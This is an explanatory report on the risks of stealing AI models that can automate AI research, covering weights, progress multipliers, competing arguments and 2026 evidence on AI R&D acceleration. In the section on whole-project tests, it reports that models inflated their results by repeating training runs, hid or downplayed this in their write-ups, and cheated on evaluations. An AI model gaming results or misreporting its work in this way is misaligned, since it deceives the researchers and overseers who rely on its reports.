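# Theft of AI systems that can automate AI research

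## What it means to steal a model that can do AI research

A research model is an AI model that can do a large part of AI research and engineering, including building its own successors. Stealing one means copying it without permission and running the copy elsewhere. The victim is the developer that trained the model, and the thief, in most discussions, is a state or a state-backed organisation. Several analysts consider such a theft worse than the theft of ordinary software because the thief could use the copy to build better models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, warns that adversaries who steal a leading model "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". How many years would be lost, if any, depends on what the thief gets and how much of AI research the model can do.

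### What the thief copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of different strengths. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs are good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model.

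Nearly all of that money goes into finding the right numbers, called weights, which the developer stores in a file. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast of AI development, the leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which would fit on a few commercial hard drives. A copy of the file holds exactly the same numbers as the original, so a computer that does the same arithmetic with them produces answers of the same quality. Someone who copies the weights has the finished product and needs suitable chips and software to run it, whereas someone who steals the plans of a jet engine still has to learn to make the engine.

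The developer keeps its own copy of the model, its staff and its chips, so it can carry on working as before, but it loses exclusive use of the model. The strategic effect of a theft therefore comes almost entirely from what the thief can do with the copy.

The developer also cannot get the file back. Bengio and colleagues note that when an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is taken down from a hosting site, people who have already stored it can keep it and pass it on. The same is true of a stolen file, but some differences favour the thief. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are on average more capable than open ones. A thief can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and does not face the legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution.

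Other differences favour the developer. The stolen copy does not receive the developer's later corrections and improvements. A thief with only the weights would also be in a similar position to users of most open-weight models, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, are released without the training code and data. People still use and modify those models, but they cannot simply repeat the process that produced them.

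Weight theft, which copies the finished model with all its abilities, differs from two other ways of taking from a developer. Theft of algorithmic secrets takes knowledge of how the developer builds and trains its models, which is useful only when the thief trains models of its own. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, reproducing some of its abilities without access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies attributed this practice to six China-based companies.

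### The work a research model would do

There is no widely accepted description of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, look for bugs, make programs more efficient and assemble data. In practice, the two jobs overlap a good deal.

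In an AI research project, someone first chooses a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at long mathematical proofs. Someone then writes the code to test it, and the team runs the experiment on a small model because a full-sized trial would cost too much. The team has to judge whether any improvement is real or a fluke, and whether it would hold in a model many times larger. If the answer is encouraging, the change goes into the training of the next big model. A model that could do every step of the project would not remove the need for work outside research, such as raising money, hiring people, and buying or renting chips.

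AI can contribute to this process to different degrees. With assistance, a person does the task and uses a model as a tool, such as when a programmer asks for help with an error message. Under partial automation, the model completes whole tasks, while people decide which tasks are worth doing and combine the results. Under full automation, AI systems drive the entire process, from choosing the question to training the successor. Toner and colleagues use the term in this sense. They deliberately draw no sharp line between helping researchers and replacing them short of full automation, because real workflows mix the two.

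Companies now use language models on a massive scale to judge other models' outputs, a job that used to need people. The models filter training data and grade solutions to problems. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. In both cases the model does a complete piece of work, but a person decided that it should be done.

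Automation may also advance unevenly across the tasks. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding. *AI 2027* expected this unevenness to last for a while. It describes a hypothetical model that is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but only as good as a 25th-percentile scientist at its company in "research taste", the ability to sense which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

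How useful a stolen model is to a thief depends heavily on how much AI research it can automate. If the model can only assist researchers, a thief with few skilled researchers would gain little from it. As the model takes over more research tasks, the thief needs fewer researchers. A model that fully automated the work would in effect give the thief a research staff, but not the chips needed for its experiments.

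### The progress multiplier

Estimating the value of such a staff requires separating two sources of AI progress. The first is growth in computing power. A developer buys more chips and uses them to train or run larger models, which are more capable but more expensive. The second is software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods that yield more capability from the same computing power, or the same capability from less. It includes both new kinds of method and small gains in efficiency. AI that does research on algorithms speeds up software progress directly, but does not by itself give anyone more chips.

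The progress multiplier is the number of times faster an organisation's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as 1.5 weeks without it. Suppose that with human researchers alone, the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality would halve every twelve months. At a multiplier of 1.5, it would halve every eight months.

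The multiplier in *AI 2027* covers everything that research involves, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so a model that writes code ten times faster than a person does not produce a multiplier of ten if the code then takes a week to run. The multiplier also excludes growth in computing power. *AI 2027* estimates that better algorithms accounted for about half of AI progress at the time. If that share is right and the supply of chips grows as before, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by about a quarter.

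The multiplier measures speed relative to ordinary research, and a high speed may not last. The forecast gives the example of a multiplier of 100 applied to a cost that had been halving every year. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but only until the easy improvements ran out. If ordinary research would have reached its limits in five to ten more years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in roughly 18 to 37 days. A large multiplier can therefore mean a short burst that brings an organisation to the same limits sooner, with no guarantee of further progress.

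The multiplier depends on the organisation using the model as well as the model itself, so stealing the weights does not guarantee the same multiplier. Two organisations with identical weights can get different multipliers if one has more chips for experiments or better people to direct the work. Each multiplier also applies to the organisation's own unaided pace. With a multiplier of 1.5, a thief that used to improve its algorithms at half the developer's speed would still move at only three quarters of the speed the developer had before it used AI. In *AI 2027*, China could raise its research speed by "nearly 50%" by stealing a model that gives its developer a multiplier of 1.5. This assumes that almost all of the benefit transfers with the weights, which is a strong assumption.

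### Why the best target may be a model nobody can buy

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, points out that the models behind the well-known chatbots spend months inside the company before the public sees them. Companies use this time partly to test the models for safety, but Toner and colleagues found that researchers inside the company also begin using them for their own work. Companies then have a commercial reason to keep a model in-house, because selling access to a model that speeds up AI research gives competitors the same advantage. That reason gets stronger the more useful the model is for research. The commentary mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserved for its own engineers.

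This changes which models are worth stealing. Any customer the developer accepts can pay to use a released model, and competitors can try to distil it. Open-weight models are also close behind. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led by less than a year. Stealing a released model gives the thief whatever remains of that lead, and freedom from the developer's prices and rules. Developers do not sell access to models they have not released. AI Frontiers therefore argues that a country that wants to move from close behind the frontier to the frontier itself would have to steal internal models while they are new.

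The argument is plausible, though the developer may keep changing an internal model after it is stolen. One of the models in *AI 2027* never really finishes training, and its weights change every day, so any copy starts to go out of date immediately. The forecast's Chinese leaders also have to decide when to steal a model. They expect a theft to succeed perhaps only once, because the developer would notice and tighten its security. Stealing early would get them a weaker model, but if they wait for a stronger one, they may no longer be able to steal it.

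Secrecy makes it hard for people outside an AI company to judge how much a theft would matter. Toner and colleagues think AI research could speed up enormously inside companies with few visible effects at first. Governments and the public would then know little about what a thief could take, and might learn of a model's abilities only after it was stolen.

### What is publicly known

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they noted other security breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Some cases cited as precedents involved stolen secrets or access to models rather than stolen weights. In 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee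 accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Such access lets people send requests to a model until somebody cuts them off, but it does not in itself give them the weights.

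The closest case since then came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for other businesses. Its investigation found that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, wrote that the data included unfinished model weights. Some weights therefore seem to have been exposed, but they belonged to a few customers of a service provider, and neither article names a frontier developer's model among them. The motive was also different. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first of the two break-ins to a known criminal group that was after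 money, and places both in a wave of attacks in which intruders hijack paid access to AI models and resell it.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, but one could have gone unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer might not notice the theft, and one that did might have reasons to keep quiet. A state that used the copy only for research in its own data centres would have no need to reveal it.

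## Why theft might raise a rival's rate of progress

The case for treating the theft of a research model as a special danger rests on four premises:

1. The model speeds up AI research for whoever runs it.
2. The thief can run it, in enough copies to make a difference.
3. The thief can turn the model's research into better models of its own.
4. Those better models speed up research further.

If only the first three are true, the thief's AI progress speeds up by a fixed factor. If the fourth is also true, its progress keeps accelerating and might set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate without more hardware. The argument also depends on a rival wanting to use a stolen model to speed up its AI research.

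Stealing an ordinary model raises the thief's level once. A model that does research also changes how fast the thief moves from there.

### A higher level or a faster pace

Suppose a rival is six months behind a developer, and both improve their algorithms at the same speed. One month of progress here means what either of them achieves in a month without AI help. The example ignores growth in computing power.

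Suppose first that a rival six months behind the developer steals an ordinary model, one that does not help with research. The rival's best model is now as good as the developer's, but its researchers know no more than they did before the theft. Everything they build themselves over the next six months is worse than the stolen model. By the time their own work catches up with it, the developer is six months ahead again, and the gap stays at six months after that. The theft has given the rival a better model to use for half a year. If the rival could also work out how the developer made the model, it would draw level and stay level for as long as the two progressed at the same pace.

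Now suppose the model doubles the pace of research. The developer keeps its own copy even if a rival steals the model, so it makes 24 months of progress in the year. A rival without the model makes only 12, and the gap grows from six months to 18. A rival that steals the model also makes 24, which keeps the gap at six months even if the rival learns nothing about the developer's methods.

The table shows where each side stands after a year, in months of progress beyond the developer's position on the day of the theft.

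| Case | Developer | Rival | Developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival steals an ordinary model and does not learn the methods | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Rival steals an ordinary model and learns the methods | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Developer has a research model and nobody steals it | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Rival steals the research model and doubles its pace | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Rival steals it but speeds up only 1.5 times | 24 | 12 | 12 |
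| Rival steals it and doubles its pace, while the developer stays at its old pace | 12 | 18 | −6 |

The ordinary model gives the rival at most six months of extra progress, however much time passes. The research model gives it 12 extra months of progress after one year and 24 after two, because the benefit grows for as long as the higher pace lasts.

A rival that speeds up does not necessarily gain on the developer. If it has fewer chips and its research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, it ends the year 12 months behind, twice as far as when it started. The rival can overtake the developer only by progressing faster than it does. That could happen if the developer slowed its research for safety reasons, in which case the rival would catch up after six months.

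If the fourth premise holds, the rival's pace would itself rise. If better models raised its speed from double to triple halfway through the year, the rival would make 30 months of progress that year instead of 24. The developer could speed up in the same way, so its lead might still be six months of progress, but at triple speed the rival could make that much progress in two months. Faster research therefore shortens any given lead in calendar time, even if the rival never overtakes the developer.

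### The main versions of the argument

The best-known statement of the danger is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, then one of the leading models, would do little for China without the methods used to train it. He worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could immediately use it to automate its own AI research, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

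A doubled pace alone would not eliminate the lead, as the example shows. Aschenbrenner's conclusion also requires that the thief's earlier disadvantage in know-how no longer matter, because the AI now does the research and both sides have the same AI. That is plausible only if the model automates the whole research process. Otherwise the thief would still depend on its own people, who were already behind.

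Aschenbrenner gave two reasons why a thief that caught up might then win. China might be able to build enormous data centres much more easily than the United States, and it might be less cautious. In 2024 he considered the theft of algorithmic secrets more urgent than the theft of weights. He estimated that American secrets could come to be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if they protected those secrets. By 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American lead at only about eight months. Leaks could explain why the lead was not larger, but so could distillation or good independent work in China.

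Aschenbrenner had a powerful state in mind, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that thieves could use stolen software to build more powerful AI without first assembling a talented research workforce. It also warns that a leaked system could keep becoming more capable after the leak. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities as well as Western organisations.

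Their warning applies only if the AI could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with little compute and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. They define catastrophic capabilities as those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, and "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. A system could therefore meet the compute condition and still need far more chips than any criminal group, and most governments, could obtain.

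Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which such rapid improvement might happen. An AI might improve its algorithms and so become better at improving them. Or it might use the same learning method repeatedly, for instance by writing training data, learning from it and then writing better data. The second route would suit a thief with few researchers, because it does not depend on a stream of new ideas. Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative and accept that rapid, cheap improvement through software alone may never happen.

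In their AI Frontiers commentary on unreleased models, Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya argue that a stolen model able to automate research, combined with China's superior energy infrastructure and willingness to build at scale, could "flip the global balance ...". According to IFP, China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

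Yet IFP also estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, because export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. More power stations cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so Delaney and Acharya's argument is strongest over several years, if China learns to make enough chips or finds other ways to get them. A stolen model might help China make them, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that advanced AI will shorten semiconductor research and development.

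In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, self-described hasty list of possible motives, Banerjee is more doubtful about the value of theft in general. Banerjee thinks a thief would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Other countries might pay for the weights, but not much if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. The important exception is an unreleased model that speeds up research. If a future OpenAI model had a multiplier of five, Banerjee argues, stealing it would make it "dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog".

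In the earlier example, the rival starts six months behind. If both sides then progress five times as fast, after a year the developer would be 60 months of progress past its starting point, and the rival would be 54 months past that same point. Without the theft, the rival would be only six months past it. The stolen model would therefore leave the rival six months of progress behind instead of 54, a gap of about five weeks at the new pace. To overtake the developer, the rival would need something more, such as better use of the model or a slowdown by the developer.

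More recent advocates think the danger arises when AI research can be fully automated. IFP expects that if an American company trains a model capable of this, foreign adversaries will prioritize stealing it, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would erase America's advantage at the worst possible moment, and concludes that American companies should not push the frontier until they can secure such a model.

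An earlier opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, makes the more modest claim that stolen internal models could help China reach long-term parity. It also suggests that Chinese companies could get around a shortage of chips by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power. This would make the second premise easier to satisfy, although a smaller copy might lose some of the ability that made the original worth stealing.

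### What the weights leave out

Banerjee also raises a serious objection to the third premise. A thief can learn a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) from stolen weights, "but not much else". Without the training code and data, the thief could have an excellent model and still be unable to make a better one. Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4 would achieve little for the same reason.

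A research model might weaken the objection because it could contain some of the missing knowledge. Banerjee mentions that the developer might train the model on internal documents that describe the developer's methods, or that the model might keep learning from its work after its main training, which is called online learning. The thief could then ask the model how the developer does things.

One reader of Banerjee's piece objected that current leading models do not reveal how they were trained, and that this information is probably not in their training data. This is a good objection for models sold to the public, since developers have good reason to keep their secrets out of them. It is weaker for a model reserved for the developer's own researchers, because such a model is more useful if its training data covers how the company works. Google's internal coding assistant is an early example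 of such a model.

Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China has benefited from stealing blueprints, but that the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems is more valuable. Lohn gave the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that makes the most advanced chips. The machines are hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience, most of it in engineers' heads.

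Companies that adopt AI agents are now writing down more of this kind of experience, because the agents need it to do their jobs. A developer that hands its research to AI may therefore create a detailed record of its know-how that thieves could copy. Thieves would have to steal this record as well as the weights, but Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too.

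The stolen model might instead work the methods out again. A thief with the weights would know the architecture and have a finished model to compare its attempts with. It would also know that the goal was achievable, which can help considerably. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little computing power can compete, recounts how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies produced their own within months.

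People did that work. A research model might do it faster, but it would still have to run experiments, and Epoch AI's essay assumes that a new training run takes about three months even when a company already knows what to do. The missing recipe would then delay the rival. In the earlier example, each month that passes before the stolen model doubles the rival's pace puts the rival one month further behind at the end of the year. A three-month delay would leave it nine months behind the developer instead of six, still far better than 18 without the theft. If rediscovering the recipe took most of a year, most of the advantage over that year would disappear, and the developer might have a much better model by then.

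### Which premises the sceptics reject

One reason to doubt the first premise, that the model speeds up research, is a lack of evidence. Although IFP wants much stronger protection for weights, it notes that Anthropic's own measurements suggest faster progress with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking had shown no recent speed-up by August 2026. It adds that even full automation might only allow the present trend to continue.

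The argument could then no longer assume an explosion, but theft would still do harm. If developers came to need automated researchers just to maintain their pace, a rival without them would slow down. Stealing a research model would let the rival keep up, so it would progress faster than it would have without the theft.

The disagreement over the second premise is about the scale at which a large state could run a stolen model. Few people doubt that it could run one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that China will probably steal the important early research models if they arrive soon, and that the United States would do the same if China were ahead. Both sides would then have similar models but differ in computing power, in how long they took to adapt to a stolen model and in how well they used it.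 Greenblatt expects computing power to matter most, because the AI could help with the other two. Theft would thus make chips more important, including those that only run models, and Greenblatt wants export controls to cover those as well.

Epoch AI's essay gives reasons to doubt the third premise, that the thief can turn the model's research into models good enough to compete. It considers whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete by inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only faster invention could take them past the frontier, while the other two mainly help them catch up. A new method closes the gap only if it helps the company with less computing power more than it helps the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has a tenfold advantage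 in computing power.

Epoch AI's essay does not examine the theft of a research model, which does not fit neatly under copying because the model would help the thief invent. But the test still applies. The developer has the same model and can run more copies of it, which the essay predicts will widen the gap between companies with many chips and companies with few, even if the difference in chips stays the same. The essay acknowledges that its evidence is limited and does not rule out a surprise from a major breakthrough.

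Anthropic goes further and calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI systems that do research would strengthen that connection. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese companies and is arguing for tighter controls on their access to chips. The reasoning is still sound, and it fits the rival in the table that speeds up only 1.5 times, but it does not show that a thief short of chips would gain nothing.

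Clymer and colleagues are themselves uncertain about the fourth premise, that better models would speed up research further. IFP warns that suitable training data might run short, and that improvement on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

Lohn questions whether China shares American companies' drive to build the most capable systems at almost any cost. In Lohn's account, China mainly wants its models to be widely used, so it offers cheap and freely available ones that are good enough for many purposes. China blocks American AI services, and as of Lohn's testimony in April 2026, it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its government also worries that foreign models could contain hidden triggers planted by their developers, which would give it reason to hesitate before letting a stolen American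 model build its own successors.

Lohn calls China's incentives mixed but thinks the motive for theft is growing, partly because leading models now offer an advantage in cyber operations and partly because outsiders cannot test models that developers withhold. Chinese interest in automated research has also become more visible. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

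The same author's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but are not yet convinced about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They could still want a stolen research model, since even a company that expected no intelligence explosion could see the value of doing two years of research in one.

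## How much today's models speed up AI research

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, mostly because of AI. In public tests from the same year, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) did research engineering well but made little progress on open research questions. A model stolen now would therefore help the thief's researchers a lot but could not replace them. Its value also depends on which models the thief already has, because any organisation able to use a stolen model can already run good ones.

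### Why the share of code misleads

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but this does not measure how much AI speeds up research, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of a project writing code and 60 percent choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 60 percent of the old time, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. If people then had to spend as long checking the code as they once spent writing it, research would go no faster, even though AI wrote all the code.

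When code is easier to produce, people also write programs they would not have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, tried to infer Anthropic's research speed from its code output. In the discussion of his analysis, one commenter reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Counts of AI activity have a similar weakness. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Its heaviest-using researchers each use more than $7,000 of AI output a day at customer prices. These figures measure how much OpenAI relies on agents, but not how much sooner it makes discoveries.

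Surveys give a better, though rough, idea of how much AI helps people. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Controlled trials should be more reliable, and Toner and colleagues mention one in which AI tools slowed some developers down. These trials have become hard to run because developers must do some tasks without AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) found that its trial was missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

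### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

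The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and did not claim that the process runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster.

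AI could be contributing a lot to progress even if progress is not accelerating. Suppose research has become harder, so that without AI the lab would now move at three quarters of its former pace. A progress multiplier of 1.33 would bring the lab back to its former pace. Its index would rise as steadily as before, and a thief who stole the model could still gain a good deal from it.

The accounts differ on what caused the recent gains. In October the company attributed the above-trend score of one of the four models, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for the Gemini 4 releases. The October report is the better evidence on speed because it is based on measurements of capability over time.

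### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

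The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. These estimates give a rough progress multiplier. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 without it. If all the progress came from better algorithms, the multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

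The multiplier is higher if some of the progress came from growth in computing power, which AI did not speed up. Suppose growth in computing power supplied half of the old pace and still contributes 0.5. Algorithms then contribute 1.5 today and would contribute 0.7 without AI, so the multiplier is about 2.1. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives a multiplier of about 1.2 to 2.1 if all the progress came from algorithms, and about 1.4 to 2.8 if computing power contributed 0.5.

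Other estimates overlap with these ranges, though the lowest starts just below them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for the Opus 5.5 model. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

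Mowshowitz also says outsiders had trouble seeing the change because public models alone could suggest a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting increase in pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which helps explain why independent benchmarks had shown no speed-up by August.

It is easier to show that progress accelerated than to show how much of the acceleration AI caused. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration too. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed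 up other developers, which suggests that it sees a good deal of value in knowledge outside the weights.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Most of Anthropic's speed-up therefore seems to come from AI working with skilled researchers, and a thief would need skilled researchers of its own.

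### Tests of whole research projects

In some tests, a model has to do research from beginning to end. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

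Neither Sol nor Fable 5 produced a useful new method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, but its method also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent after adjusting for the slower training and excluding gains made by breaking the rules. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which raised the odds of getting a good score by chance. Their working notes showed awareness that this would inflate the results, but Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Anyone using such a model has to check its work, so a thief with few experts might waste computing power on methods that do nothing.

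Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reproducing the method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that models still have difficulty carrying out a good idea even when they do not have to come up with it.

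In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no single score to optimize. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' authors, asked to judge the results, rejected both.

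The agents used AI reviewers to check their drafts. On one paper, the agent's own review recommended rejection in all ten rounds of revision, R&D World reported. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human judges later found, but the agents continued in unpromising directions and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Two papers are a small sample, but the failure resembles Fable 5.1's. The agents could do the individual steps but made poor decisions about what to do next.

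METR's November 2026 results fit this pattern. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress on the skills needed for AI research. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

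Measuring the strongest models has also become difficult. METR often estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number, but did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research.

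The companies sometimes describe their models as more independent than these tests suggest. According to The Decoder, Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model on its own, from a fairly vague instruction. The article also reports Anthropic's claim in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work. That percentage has the same problem as the share of code, because a few decisions about which projects to pursue can matter more than hundreds of small ones.

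Still, public tests may underrate what a developer can do with its own models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. Epoch AI examined only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Models are also improving at routine research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about 65 percent of the requirements on a set of Epoch AI's own work tasks, whereas models had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt.

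### Why experts disagree about what comes next

At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues organised, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The organisers traced the disagreement to different assumptions about how research works.

Those who expected rapid progress thought that AI would take over a growing share of research, and that faster research would soon overcome the remaining obstacles. They could be wrong in at least three ways. Each improvement could require so many resources that progress levels off even as AI does more of the work. AI could speed up coding and experiments while people remain the bottleneck elsewhere, as in the coding example. Or progress could be fast but keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

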